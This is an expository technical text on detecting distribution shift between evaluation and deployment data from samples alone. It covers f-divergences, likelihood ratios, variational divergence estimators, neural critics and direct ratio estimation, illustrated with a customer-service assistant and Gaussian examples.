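# Detecting distribution shift between evaluation and deployment data from samples alone

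## What is compared, and what is unknown

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to evaluate a system and the data the system receives in use. An evaluation result is an average over the evaluation data, so it may not hold for a different population. Detecting a shift from samples alone means comparing two collections of examples without a formula for the process that produced either.

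Suppose a company tests a customer-service assistant on 1,000 questions, puts it on its website, and logs 1,000 questions that customers ask over the next month. The evaluation distribution, P, is the probability distribution that the test questions came from, and the deployment distribution, Q, is the one that the logged questions came from. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) similarly compares 1,000 real prompts from before deployment with 1,000 from after it, but its P is the distribution of prompts used to fine-tune a model, not of evaluation inputs.

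The company could also compare outputs, with P as the distribution of the assistant's answers in the test and Q as the distribution of its answers to customers. If nobody has changed the assistant between the test and deployment, the distribution of its answers can differ only if the distribution of the questions does. Some differences in the questions may not appear in the answers, because two different questions can receive the same answer. If the provider has replaced the underlying model, the answers can shift even if the questions don't.

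Here p(x) is the probability that P gives to a particular input x (or the probability per unit of volume, where x is continuous), and q(x) is the same under Q. If both were known, comparing P and Q would only take arithmetic. But calculating the probability that the next customer types a given sentence would require a model of who visits the website, what has gone wrong with their orders and how they phrase a complaint. A language model gives a probability to any sentence, but this can differ from the probability that a customer types it. The density of outputs is also unknown, even though a language model computes the probability of each answer as it generates it. A provider may withhold those probabilities, and each is the probability of an answer given a particular question. The density of answers is the average of these over all the questions in P, so calculating it requires the unknown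 distribution of questions.

Only the samples are available, and nearly every method treats them as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from the same distribution. Test questions may come close to this if someone drew them at random from a larger bank. Logs fit the assumption less well, because one customer may send twelve messages about one lost parcel, and the mix of questions differs between Monday morning and Saturday night. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of methods for monitoring changing environments, handles the changing mix by giving each moment its own distribution and treating the data in a time window as a sample from the average over that window. For a month of logs, Q is then the monthly average, and if the customers changed abruptly in the last week, three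 weeks of old questions dilute the difference. Repeated messages are harder to handle, because twelve near-copies carry less information than messages from twelve separate customers, and a method that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of its result.

### Whether, how much and where

Asking whether two samples "differ" combines three questions that need different tools. A two-sample test checks whether there is any shift, at a stated false-alarm rate. A divergence measures how large the shift is. The likelihood ratio, a function on the inputs, shows which inputs have become more common and which rarer. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. With a million logged questions, a test will detect a change too small to matter, and of two shifts of equal size, one may affect refund disputes and the other greetings.

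Hinder and colleagues divide the task in much this way, and observe that many detectors first compute the size of a shift, then raise an alarm if it passes a threshold. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), an empirical comparison of shift detectors on images, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton aim to detect a shift, characterise it and judge whether it does harm. Harm is distinct from size because it depends on how well the system handles the inputs that have become common, which cannot be determined by comparing inputs.

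### The likelihood ratio and the divergences

The likelihood ratio, r(x) = q(x)/p(x), is how many times as probable an input is in deployment as in evaluation. Suppose 10% of the test questions and 30% of the customers' questions are in Spanish, and nothing else has changed. Then r is 3 on every Spanish question and 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, on every other question. The average of r under P is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1. This average is 1 whenever r is finite everywhere that Q puts probability.

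That last condition concerns the support, the set of inputs to which a distribution gives positive probability. If customers can ask questions in Portuguese but the test could never have contained one, r is infinite for those questions. Work on ratio estimation usually assumes this doesn't happen. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020), for instance, requires the support of the numerator to lie inside that of the denominator. Samples alone are a poor guide to whether this is true, because a kind of question with a probability of one in a thousand under P is missing from 37% of tests of 1,000 questions.

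An f-divergence turns the ratio into one number. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it over the evaluation distribution:

D_f(Q||P) = E_P[f(r)]

E_P is the average under P. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Since r averages 1 under P, the result is at least f(1) = 0. Four choices of f are common in the literature, and each gives zero only when P and Q are the same.

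- KL divergence has f(t) = t log t. Weighting by r turns an average under P into an average under Q, so KL(Q||P) = E_P[r log r] = E_Q[log r], the mean log ratio over deployment inputs, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).
- Chi-squared divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)², which makes it the variance of r under P.
- Squared Hellinger distance has f(t) = ½(√t − 1)² and runs from 0 to 1.
- Total variation has f(t) = ½|t − 1|. It equals the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event, and also runs from 0 to 1.

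For the Spanish questions, KL is 0.15 nats, chi-squared is 0.44, squared Hellinger is 0.03 and total variation is 0.20. The event that attains the total variation is "the question is in Spanish", which has probability 30% under Q and 10% under P. When Q puts probability outside the support of P, KL and chi-squared become infinite, while squared Hellinger and total variation stay at or below 1.

The KL divergence from P to Q generally differs from the KL divergence from Q to P, so a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing its direction. *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2009) defines f-divergences as above but takes f(t) = −log t, which gives the KL divergence from P to Q, an average under P.

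### A case with known answers

Real prompts never come with a true divergence against which to check an estimate. A pair of normal distributions does. Let P = N(0,1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and Q = N(m,1), the same bell curve moved to the right by m. Subtracting the two log densities gives

log r(x) = x²/2 − (x − m)²/2 = mx − m²/2

The squares cancel, so log r is linear in x. Its average under Q, where x has mean m, is m² − m²/2 = m²/2, which is the KL divergence (by symmetry, the other direction gives the same value). The chi-squared divergence is the variance of r under P. The average of r² under P is exp(m²), and subtracting 1 gives the variance, exp(m²) − 1. For total variation, the event whose probability differs most between P and Q is the set where r exceeds 1, which is all x above m/2. Q gives it probability Φ(m/2) and P gives it 1 − Φ(m/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution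 function of the standard normal, so the difference is 2Φ(m/2) − 1.

| Shift m | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Squared Hellinger | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| formula | m²/2 | exp(m²) − 1 | 1 − exp(−m²/8) | 2Φ(m/2) − 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 53.6 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,102 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

A total variation of 0.38 means that, if a single number is drawn with equal chance from P or Q, the best possible rule for guessing its source is right 69% of the time. Here, that rule is to guess Q whenever the number is above 0.5. As m goes from 1 to 3, total variation slightly more than doubles, KL grows ninefold, and chi-squared grows by a factor of more than 4,700. All the columns measure the same shift, so whether it counts as large depends heavily on the choice of divergence.

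### Covariate, label and concept shift

An evaluation usually involves a label y as well as an input x, such as the right answer or the correct diagnosis. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its makers train it in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and in January it classifies 5% of patients as having it.

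Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the label does not, so p(x) and q(x) differ while p(y|x) = q(y|x). This happens when a hospital starts to take older patients, provided that a given X-ray still means the same thing. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label does not, so p(y) and q(y) differ while p(x|y) = q(x|y). An outbreak is most naturally treated as label shift, because more people are ill but an ill person's lungs look the same as before. Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. If the customer-service company shortens its refund period, customers may ask the same questions as before, but answers that were right last month are now wrong.

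The names describe what one assumes to be constant, and they overlap. Lipton and colleagues point out that the probability of pneumonia given a cough may rise substantially in an epidemic, so a label shift can change p(y|x) too. Hinder and colleagues instead use "virtual drift" for any change in p(x) and "real drift" for any change in p(y|x).

Covariate shift is by definition a change in p(x), so enough unlabelled inputs will reveal it. Label shift changes p(x) indirectly, because the inputs are a mixture of those each label produces. Changing the labels' proportions changes the mixture, unless inputs with different labels are too alike. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier's predictions are enough to detect label shift. For example, if a classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 2% of healthy ones, the share of patients flagged is 0.02 + 0.88 × prevalence,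 which changes exactly when the prevalence changes. The share would stay the same despite a change in prevalence only if the classifier flagged ill and healthy patients equally often. The proof excludes that case by requiring the table of predictions against true labels to be an invertible matrix. It also assumes that the shift is a label shift and that every label in deployment had some probability in the training data.

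Concept shift that leaves the input distribution p(x) unchanged cannot be detected from the inputs alone. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that p(x) determines the distribution of any statistic computed from the inputs, so if p(x) does not change, neither does that distribution. The same applies to the system's own answers and confidence scores, because an unchanged system computes them from the inputs.

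Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, injected concept shift and label shift into ten datasets. Their detector monitors a pretrained classifier for tabular data and needs no labels for the deployment batch. They created concept shift by permuting the labels without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of the ten datasets the detector's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a shifted batch above an unshifted one, where 0.5 is random guessing) stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth it rose from 0.57 to 0.79 because the sampling procedure had slightly disturbed the inputs. These results follow almost necessarily from the argument above, so the label-shift results are more informative. Skewing the class proportions gave an AUROC of 0.92 or higher on seven datasets, but no more than 0.58 on two others, Bank Marketing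 and Diabetes Readmission, because the classes there have largely overlapping inputs. Each setting used only two random seeds, so small differences in these figures mean little.

A change in p(x) does not show which kind of shift has happened, because the same two samples of inputs fit a constant p(y|x) and a changed one equally well. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) therefore treats the kind of shift as an assumption: assuming label shift, one monitors the model's predictions, and assuming covariate shift, one can check whether inputs are moving into regions where the model did badly on labelled data. Labels for a sample of deployment inputs would remove this limitation, because one could then compare (x, y) pairs instead of inputs alone.

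### Why not estimate both densities and divide

The obvious way to get r, estimating p from one sample and q from the other and dividing, works tolerably in one dimension, where one can compare the bars of two histograms, but in many dimensions the data are too sparse. Papamakarios (2019), in *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference*, calculates how many points drawn uniformly at random from a cube with sides of length 1 one should expect to need before one lands within 0.01 of a given location. The answer is 50 on a line and more than a thousand trillion in eight dimensions. Common numerical representations of text have hundreds of dimensions.

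Dividing one estimate by the other then magnifies the errors. Suppose that at some input p is 0.002 and q is 0.02, so r is 10. Estimates of 0.001 and 0.03 are off by factors of 2 and 1.5, but their ratio is 30, which is off by a factor of 3. The error is greatest where p is small, on the inputs that the evaluation hardly covered, which are the ones a shift detector is meant to find. *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024) gives this magnification of errors as the reason to model the ratio directly.

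Vladimir Vapnik advised against solving a harder problem as an intermediate step, and *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) applies his advice by estimating the ratio directly instead of estimating each density first. Although the ratio involves two densities, it can be easier to estimate than either one because much of what makes them complicated cancels. In the Spanish example, p and q each encode everything about how customers write, while r takes only two values. In the Gaussian example, log p and log q are parabolas and log r is a line. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) argues that the direct method has its clearest advantage when the difference is confined to a small part of the space or to a few dimensions. A real shift may not be confined in this way, and a wholesale change of users could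 produce a ratio as complicated as the densities.

Density estimation can work in high dimension. Papamakarios notes that building in assumptions such as smoothness and symmetry has made good density models of images and audio possible. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) models the likelihoods with normalizing flows (neural networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one and keep track of the density). It claims that this holds up better as dimension rises than training a classifier to separate the samples. The claim comes from the method's own advocates and concerns genomic data, so it may not carry over to prompts.

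The shortcut of fitting a density to the evaluation inputs alone, then flagging any deployment input that scores low, can miss a shift. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several types of generative model on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers, which were absent from the training data, than to the animals and vehicles, so a detector of this kind would not have flagged the house numbers.

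Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan estimate the divergence without needing either density. They rewrite it as a maximisation over functions in which P and Q appear only through averages, which one can estimate from samples.

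## Writing a divergence as a search over functions

An f-divergence is the average of f(r) under P, but r is unknown when we have only samples. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan avoid needing r by replacing the curve f with the straight lines that lie beneath it. In the equation of a line, r appears only as a multiplier of the slope, and the average of r times the slope under P equals the average of the slope under Q.

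### The convex conjugate

A convex curve never dips below its tangents. Take a line with slope u and slide it upwards until it just touches f from below. Its height at t is then ut − f*(u), where

f*(u) = sup over t of {ut − f(t)}

Here "sup" means the least upper bound, which is the maximum whenever some t attains it. The function f* is the convex conjugate of f. Since ut − f(t) never exceeds f*(u), rearranging gives

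f(t) ≥ ut − f*(u), for every t and every u

The two sides are equal when u = f'(t), the slope of f at t.

For KL divergence, f(t) = t log t. The derivative of ut − t log t with respect to t is u − log t − 1, which is zero at t = exp(u − 1), and substituting this gives f*(u) = exp(u − 1). In the example where the share of Spanish questions rises from 10% to 30%, r is 3 on a Spanish question, and f(3) = 3 log 3, or about 3.30. The tangent to f at t = 3 has slope 1 + log 3, about 2.10, and equals f(3) there. The line with slope 2 reaches 2 × 3 − e, about 3.28, at the same point, so a small error in the slope lowers the value only slightly.

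### The variational formula

Now let the slope vary from input to input, and write T(x) for the slope chosen at x. The inequality above, with t = r(x) and u = T(x), becomes

f(r(x)) ≥ T(x)r(x) − f*(T(x))

Average both sides under P. The left side becomes the divergence. On the right, p(x) × r(x) = q(x), so the average of T(x)r(x) under P is the average of T under Q. Therefore

D_f(Q||P) ≥ E_Q[T] − E_P[f*(T)]

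for any function T whose averages exist. Setting T(x) = f'(r(x)) makes the two sides equal at every x, so the best choice of T recovers the divergence exactly:

D_f(Q||P) = sup over T of {E_Q[T] − E_P[f*(T)]}

This is Lemma 1 of Nguyen and colleagues, who write φ for f and f for T. The function T is the critic, which other papers call a witness function or a discriminator. Many of them also swap P and Q, so their formulas need translating before use.

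Both terms on the right are averages, so we can estimate them from samples. Suppose we guess a critic T that equals 2 on Spanish questions and 1 on all others. If 300 of 1,000 logged questions are in Spanish, the average of T over the log is 1.30. If 100 of 1,000 test questions are in Spanish, the average of exp(T − 1) over the test is 0.1 × e + 0.9, or 1.17. The difference is 0.13 nats, while the true KL divergence is 0.15. A critic that equals 1 everywhere gives exactly 0.

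The guess did well because errors in the critic have only a second-order effect near the optimum. *Optimizing Variational Representations of Divergences and Accelerating their Statistical Estimation* (Birrell, Katsoulakis and Pantazis, 2020) calculates the curvature there. For KL, a small critic error ψ(x) lowers the estimate by about half the average of ψ² under Q, so an error of 0.1 everywhere lowers it by about 0.005 nats.

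### Conjugates and ideal critics

The same calculation for the other three divergences gives the following table, in which abs(t − 1) is the absolute value of t − 1.

| Divergence | f(t) | f*(u) | Values T may take | Ideal critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | exp(u − 1) | any | 1 + log r |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | u + u²/4 | any | 2(r − 1) |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√t − 1)² | u/(1 − 2u) | below ½ | ½(1 − 1/√r) |
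| Total variation | ½ abs(t − 1) | u | from −½ to ½ | ½ where r > 1, −½ where r < 1 |

Some papers use a different scale. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (Sreekumar and Goldfeld, 2021) defines total variation and squared Hellinger distance as twice the values used here, so both run from 0 to 2 and the total variation critic ranges from −1 to 1. On that scale the running example, N(0,1) against N(1,1), has a total variation of 0.77 instead of 0.38. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) defines total variation as in the table above but doubles the squared Hellinger distance, so readers have to check the scale of each divergence separately.

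The limits on T matter when customers send questions that the test could never have contained. Those questions add nothing to the average under P, so raising the critic's scores on them carries no penalty. KL and chi-squared put no upper limit on T and become infinite, while the other two stay finite because they cap T at ½.

Total variation needs separate treatment because its f has a corner at t = 1, where the slope jumps from −½ to ½. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, warn that the rule T = f'(r) needs care for such divergences. Nguyen and colleagues handle the corner by allowing any slope whose line touches the curve without crossing it, so every value of T from −½ to ½ is equally good where r = 1. Elsewhere the ideal critic depends only on which of the two distributions makes an input more probable. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic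 Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) points out that this makes it a binary classifier. In the other three rows one can solve for r from T (for KL, r = exp(T − 1)), so fitting a critic also yields an estimate of the likelihood ratio.

### The Donsker-Varadhan formula

KL divergence has a second variational formula, which comes from work by the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan on the probabilities of rare events:

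KL(Q||P) = sup over T of {E_Q[T] − log E_P[exp T]}

To compare it with the first formula, it helps to move the ideal critic from 1 + log r to log r. Replacing T by T + 1 in E_Q[T] − E_P[exp(T − 1)] gives

E_Q[T] − E_P[exp T] + 1

which is the version that Sreekumar and Goldfeld use. The two expressions differ only in how they treat the number y = E_P[exp T]. One subtracts y − 1 and the other subtracts log y. Since log y ≤ y − 1 for every positive y, the Donsker-Varadhan value is at least as high for the same critic, and the two are equal only when y = 1.

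A higher value would be no advantage if it could overshoot the divergence. Birrell and colleagues show why it cannot, by subtracting a constant c from the critic and asking which c is best. The first formula becomes

E_Q[T] − c − exp(−c) × E_P[exp T] + 1

Its derivative with respect to c is zero at c = log E_P[exp T], which is the best constant. With that choice the last two terms cancel, leaving the Donsker-Varadhan expression. This expression is therefore the first formula evaluated at a shifted version of the same critic, so it is also a lower bound on the divergence. *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling* (2026) derives the Donsker-Varadhan expression the same way.

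In the running example with m = 1, the true log ratio is x − ½ and the KL divergence is 0.5. The critic T(x) = x has the right slope but is too high by ½. Its average under Q is 1, and the average of exp(x) under P is exp(½), or about 1.65. The first formula therefore gives 1 − 1.65 + 1 = 0.35. Donsker-Varadhan gives 1 − ½ = 0.5, which is exact because adding a constant to the critic doesn't change the formula's value. With the first formula, the best critic of the form ax has a slope of about 0.75 and gives 0.43, which is closer but still below the true value of 0.5.

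Donsker-Varadhan has a smaller advantage when the critic's error is not a constant. For the guessed critic on the Spanish questions, it gives 0.14 nats and the first formula gives 0.13. Birrell and colleagues use a curvature calculation to show that a small error ψ lowers the Donsker-Varadhan value by about half the variance of ψ under Q, instead of half the average of ψ².

When samples replace the true averages, the logarithm makes the second formula's estimate slightly too high on average. The first formula is a difference of two sample means, which is correct on average for a fixed critic. The second subtracts the logarithm of a sample mean, which is on average below the logarithm of the true mean because the logarithm is concave.

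### Tighter formulas for other divergences

Ruderman, Reid and colleagues (2012), in *Tighter Variational Representations of f-Divergences via Restriction to Probability Measures*, found that every f-divergence has a counterpart to Donsker-Varadhan. The conjugate f* comes from a maximisation over all values of t at each input separately, and so ignores the fact that a likelihood ratio must average 1 under P. Enforcing that fact gives a formula that is at least as high for every critic and has the same supremum. Ruderman and colleagues state it as an abstract maximisation over probability distributions, which Birrell and colleagues turn into a search over one constant:

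D_f(Q||P) = sup over T and c of {E_Q[T] − c − E_P[f*(T − c)]}

For chi-squared, the best constant is the mean of T under P. Birrell and colleagues also let the critic be multiplied by a constant, and the result is then the squared difference between the critic's two means, divided by its variance under P:

(E_Q[T] − E_P[T])² / Var_P[T]

With T(x) = x in the running example, the original chi-squared formula gives 0.75 and this one gives 1, while the true value is 1.72. This critic gives the exact KL divergence under Donsker-Varadhan, but it misses more than 40% of the chi-squared divergence because the ideal critic for chi-squared is 2(r − 1). That function rises exponentially in x, and a linear function stays linear however it is shifted or scaled.

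Ruderman and colleagues tested their formula against the estimator of Nguyen and colleagues on pairs of beta distributions, whose KL divergence has a known formula. They drew 100 points from each distribution in each run, and the results below are averages over 250 runs. Both methods searched a class of smooth functions built from kernels (measures of similarity between points).

| True KL (nats) | Tighter formula | Original formula |
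|---|---|---|
| 0.183 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.959 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 3.704 | 2.79 | 2.68 |
| 4.264 | 1.40 | 0.99 |

The tighter formula gave a closer estimate each time, but the improvement is small compared with the remaining shortfall. In the last row, Q is uniform between 0 and 1 while P is concentrated around ½, so the sample from P has few or no points across much of Q's range. Even the tighter formula recovered only a third of the divergence. Adding nine dimensions of pure noise lowered the estimate from 1.40 to 1.20.

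Both methods' average estimates were below the true value for all seven pairs of distributions, with and without the noise. A method based on distances to nearest neighbours could overestimate, and with the noise added it gave 8.27 nats for a true value of 3.704. Ruderman and colleagues therefore recommend variational methods where false alarms are the main worry. However, the tendency to underestimate is not guaranteed, because it depends on how flexible the critic is, and the two variational methods both penalised complicated critics.

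### Neural networks as critics

In *f-GAN*, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) used a neural network as the critic, to train generative models rather than to detect shifts. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces artificial images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Nowozin and colleagues showed that the original GAN objective is a case of the variational formula, with the discriminator as critic, and that any f-divergence could take its place. Training adjusts the critic's weights to raise E_Q[T] − E_P[f*(T)] and the generator's weights to lower it. To keep T within its permitted range, they apply a final function to the critic network's output. For squared Hellinger distance on their doubled scale, where T must be below 1, this function turns an unrestricted output v into 1 − exp(−v).

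One of their experiments fitted a single normal distribution to a mixture of normals, a problem small enough to solve numerically. For KL, the best possible fit had a divergence of 0.2831, and the critic's estimate at the end of training was 0.2801. For Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, the figures were 0.5705 and 0.5151. The trained fit can't have had a lower divergence than the best one, so the critic's estimate must have been too low by at least about 1% for KL and 10% for Jeffreys. The data were one-dimensional, the critic was a network with two hidden layers, and each training step used 1,024 points from each distribution.

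Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, put a neural critic into the Donsker-Varadhan formula. Their method, MINE, estimates mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the distribution of real pairs and the distribution the pairs would have if the two variables were independent. Shuffling the pairs gives a sample from the second distribution, so the task is again to compare two samples. On pairs of twenty-dimensional normal variables, MINE came closer to the true value than a nearest-neighbour estimator did, and a version using the first KL formula gave a looser estimate.

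The logarithm also causes a problem when training on small batches. The gradient of log E_P[exp T] is a ratio of two averages, and estimating that ratio from each small batch gives a biased result. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by replacing the denominator with a moving average over recent batches. The first formula has no logarithm, so it avoids the problem. Donsker-Varadhan has still been the more influential starting point, and *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) traces most neural estimators of mutual information back to it, directly or indirectly.

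Researchers now use neural critics to measure differences in fields far from image generation. *Every Fixed Metric Has a Blind Spot* (2026) trains one to measure how realistic weather forecasts are, and cautions that the result is "a variational estimate rather than an exact divergence". The result is inexact partly because training searches only the functions the network can represent.

### What a small estimate means

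If a critic fitted to a very large sample estimates a divergence close to zero, either the inputs have hardly changed or they have changed in a way that no function in the class can detect. For example, let P = N(0,1) and Q = N(0,4), which has the same mean but four times the variance. The KL divergence of Q from P is 0.81 nats. A linear critic ax + b has an average of b under Q, while log E_P[exp T] is b + a²/2, so Donsker-Varadhan gives −a²/2. The best linear critic is therefore a constant, and the estimate is 0 however many samples there are. Adding x² to the class fixes this, since the true log ratio is 3x²/8 − log 2. Similarly, a critic given only the length of each customer's message would miss a switch from billing questions to refund disputes of the same length.

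To avoid this loss, the class must contain a function equal to a slope of f at the likelihood ratio, according to *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025), which uses the formula to evaluate graph generators. Sreekumar and Goldfeld call the part of the divergence that the class misses the approximation error, and the error from using finite samples the estimation error. The approximation error can only lower the result. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) argues this for MINE, because restricting the search to neural networks can only shrink the set of critics, so with enough data the estimate cannot exceed the true value. Training can also fail to find the best function in the class, and *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) lists unstable optimisation among the practical weaknesses of neural estimators.

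The lower bound holds for the true averages, but with limited data the estimate can be too high because a flexible critic can fit chance differences between the samples. Birrell and colleagues consider a finite set of outcomes and a critic that can take any value on each. The maximisation then returns the divergence between the two samples, which is a biased estimate of the divergence between the distributions. For free text, the bias can be unlimited. If someone draws two sets of 1,000 questions from the same bank, hardly any wording will appear in both, so a critic that has memorised every message can give one set arbitrarily high scores and the other arbitrarily low ones.

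The usual protection is to fit the critic on one part of the data and calculate the averages on another. Ribero and colleagues do this with the likelihood ratio, which they estimate from one part of each sample, convert into a critic, and score on the rest. Once the critic is fixed, the fresh data played no part in choosing it, so the first formula's estimate is right on average for that critic's lower bound. Its variance, for n fresh points from each distribution, is

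(Var_Q[T] + Var_P[f*(T)]) / n

In the running example with m = 1 and the ideal KL critic, the two variances are 1 and e − 1. With 1,000 independent points on each side, the standard error is about 0.05, and the true value is 0.5.

A value well above zero on fresh data is therefore evidence of a shift even if the critic is crude, but a value near zero shows only that this critic, trained on this much data, did not detect one. To learn more, one can plant a shift of known size, for example by replacing a fifth of the logged questions with Spanish ones, and rerun the whole procedure. If the estimate stays near zero, the critic has missed the planted shift. If it rises to about the right level, the procedure can detect a change of language of that size, though it may still miss a change in what customers ask about.

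## Estimating the likelihood ratio from two samples

A fitted KL critic provides an estimate of the likelihood ratio r, because the ideal critic is log r plus a constant. The ratio is more useful than the divergence for finding out which inputs have become more common. Several methods estimate the ratio directly. Like the variational formula, they replace the average of r × h under P, for any function h, with the average of h under Q, so their losses need only the two samples. Below, g is a candidate for r, mean_P is the average over the evaluation sample, and mean_Q is the average over the deployment sample.

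### The convex estimator

Writing log g for the critic T in E_Q[T] − E_P[exp T] + 1, and using sample averages, gives the estimator of Nguyen and colleagues:

maximise mean_Q[log g] − mean_P[g] + 1, over positive functions g

The g that maximises the objective estimates r, and the maximum value estimates KL(Q||P). (Their paper estimates p/q, so its formulas swap the two samples.) The objective is concave in g, so if the functions searched form a convex set, a solver cannot get stuck at a local maximum. g still has to be constrained, because a function that fits the individual sample points too closely can increase the objective without bound.

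Nguyen and colleagues limit the complexity of g, measured by I(g), which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The constrained version of their estimator searches only functions with I(g) ≤ M. M must be at least as large as the complexity of the true ratio, which is unknown in practice. The penalised version instead subtracts (λ/2)I(g)² from the objective, so the user has to choose λ.

To compute the penalised version, they use a Gaussian kernel, K(x,y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The functions built from this kernel form an infinite-dimensional space, but the solution depends on the data only through the similarities between pairs of points. With n points in each sample, the search reduces to a convex problem in n positive weights. One form models g itself with the kernel. The other models log g and has one weight α_i for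 each evaluation point x_i:

log g(x) = (1/λ) × [average of K(y_j, x) over deployment points y_j − sum of α_i K(x_i, x)]

At the solution, n × α_i is the estimated ratio at x_i. The log ratio is high where x resembles the deployment points more than it resembles the reweighted evaluation points.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both forms, modelling g and modelling log g, on eight pairs of distributions, four in one dimension and four in two or three. Sample sizes ran from 100 to 10,000 or more, with 250 repetitions of each setting. They compared both with an estimator that divides the space into cells containing equal numbers of points. Modelling log g generally converged fastest to the true KL divergence. Modelling g did about as well as the cell method in one dimension, but its estimate did not converge in the last example, which they attribute to strong bias in the function class. The cell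 method was sensitive to cell size and did noticeably worse in three dimensions. However, their convergence theorem does not cover the log form, which did best, and experiments in at most three dimensions are weak evidence about text embeddings with hundreds.

### Classification

An ordinary classifier can also estimate the ratio. *Learning under Target Shift* lists this among the early direct methods, citing work from 1998. Pool the n_P evaluation inputs and n_Q deployment inputs, label each deployment input 1 and each evaluation input 0, and fit a classifier whose output s(x) is the probability of label 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of label 1 given x are the odds before seeing x, n_Q/n_P, multiplied by the ratio of the densities:

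s(x)/(1 − s(x)) = (n_Q/n_P) × q(x)/p(x)

Rearranging gives

r(x) = (n_P/n_Q) × s(x)/(1 − s(x))

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) derives the same formula and applies it to the features of a trained network instead of the raw inputs.

Suppose the customer-service company has 1,000 test questions, 100 of them in Spanish, and 4,000 logged questions, 1,200 of them in Spanish. If a classifier sees only a question's language, its best estimate of the probability that the question came from the logs is the proportion of logged questions among all the pooled questions in that language.

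| Language | Test | Logged | s | Odds | r = odds × 1,000/4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 100 | 1,200 | 0.923 | 12 | 3 |
| Other | 900 | 2,800 | 0.757 | 3.11 | 0.78 |

Questions in other languages have become rarer, but without the factor n_P/n_Q, the odds of 3.11 would suggest that they had become three times as common. If the company keeps a random 1,000 of the logged questions, about 300 will be in Spanish, so s falls to 0.75 but r is still 3. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) points out that over-sampling or under-sampling either group leaves the ratio unchanged, as long as the formula uses the proportions in the classifier's training data.

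The probabilities s have to be accurate, not just rank the inputs correctly. Since log r is the log-odds plus a constant, a small error δ in s changes log r by about δ/(s(1 − s)). With samples of equal size, overstating s by 0.01 raises r by about 4% when s is 0.5 but roughly doubles it, from 49 to 99, when s is 0.98.

An overconfident classifier makes every ratio too extreme. In the Spanish example with equal sample sizes, doubling the log-odds squares each ratio, so 3 becomes 9 and 0.78 becomes 0.60. The average of log r over the deployment log, which estimates the KL divergence, also doubles, from 0.15 to 0.31 nats. One check is whether the estimated ratio averages close to 1 over held-out evaluation inputs. Here it averages 1.44. A poorly calibrated classifier can still pass this check, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Overconfidence of this kind doesn't change how the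 inputs rank by estimated ratio, so the classifier can still show where the shift is.

### Least-squares and KL fitting

Two other procedures fit g without a classifier. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (Hines and Miles, 2025) traces them to papers from 2007 and 2009. Both have "importance" in their names because statisticians use the ratio to weight each observation.

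Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) minimises the average squared error under P, ½E_P[(g − r)²]. Expanding the square gives a term in g², a cross term and a constant. The cross term is the average of r × g under P, which equals the average of g under Q, so the loss is

½ mean_P[g²] − mean_Q[g]

Let g(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features and θ a list of coefficients. The loss is then quadratic in θ, and its minimum has a formula:

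θ = (H + λI)⁻¹h

H is the average of φφᵀ over the evaluation sample, h is the average of φ over the deployment sample, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small penalty that keeps the solution stable. *Machine Failure Detection Based on Projected Quantum Models* (2026) uses uLSIF for its speed and stability, and computes a chi-squared divergence from the fitted ratio.

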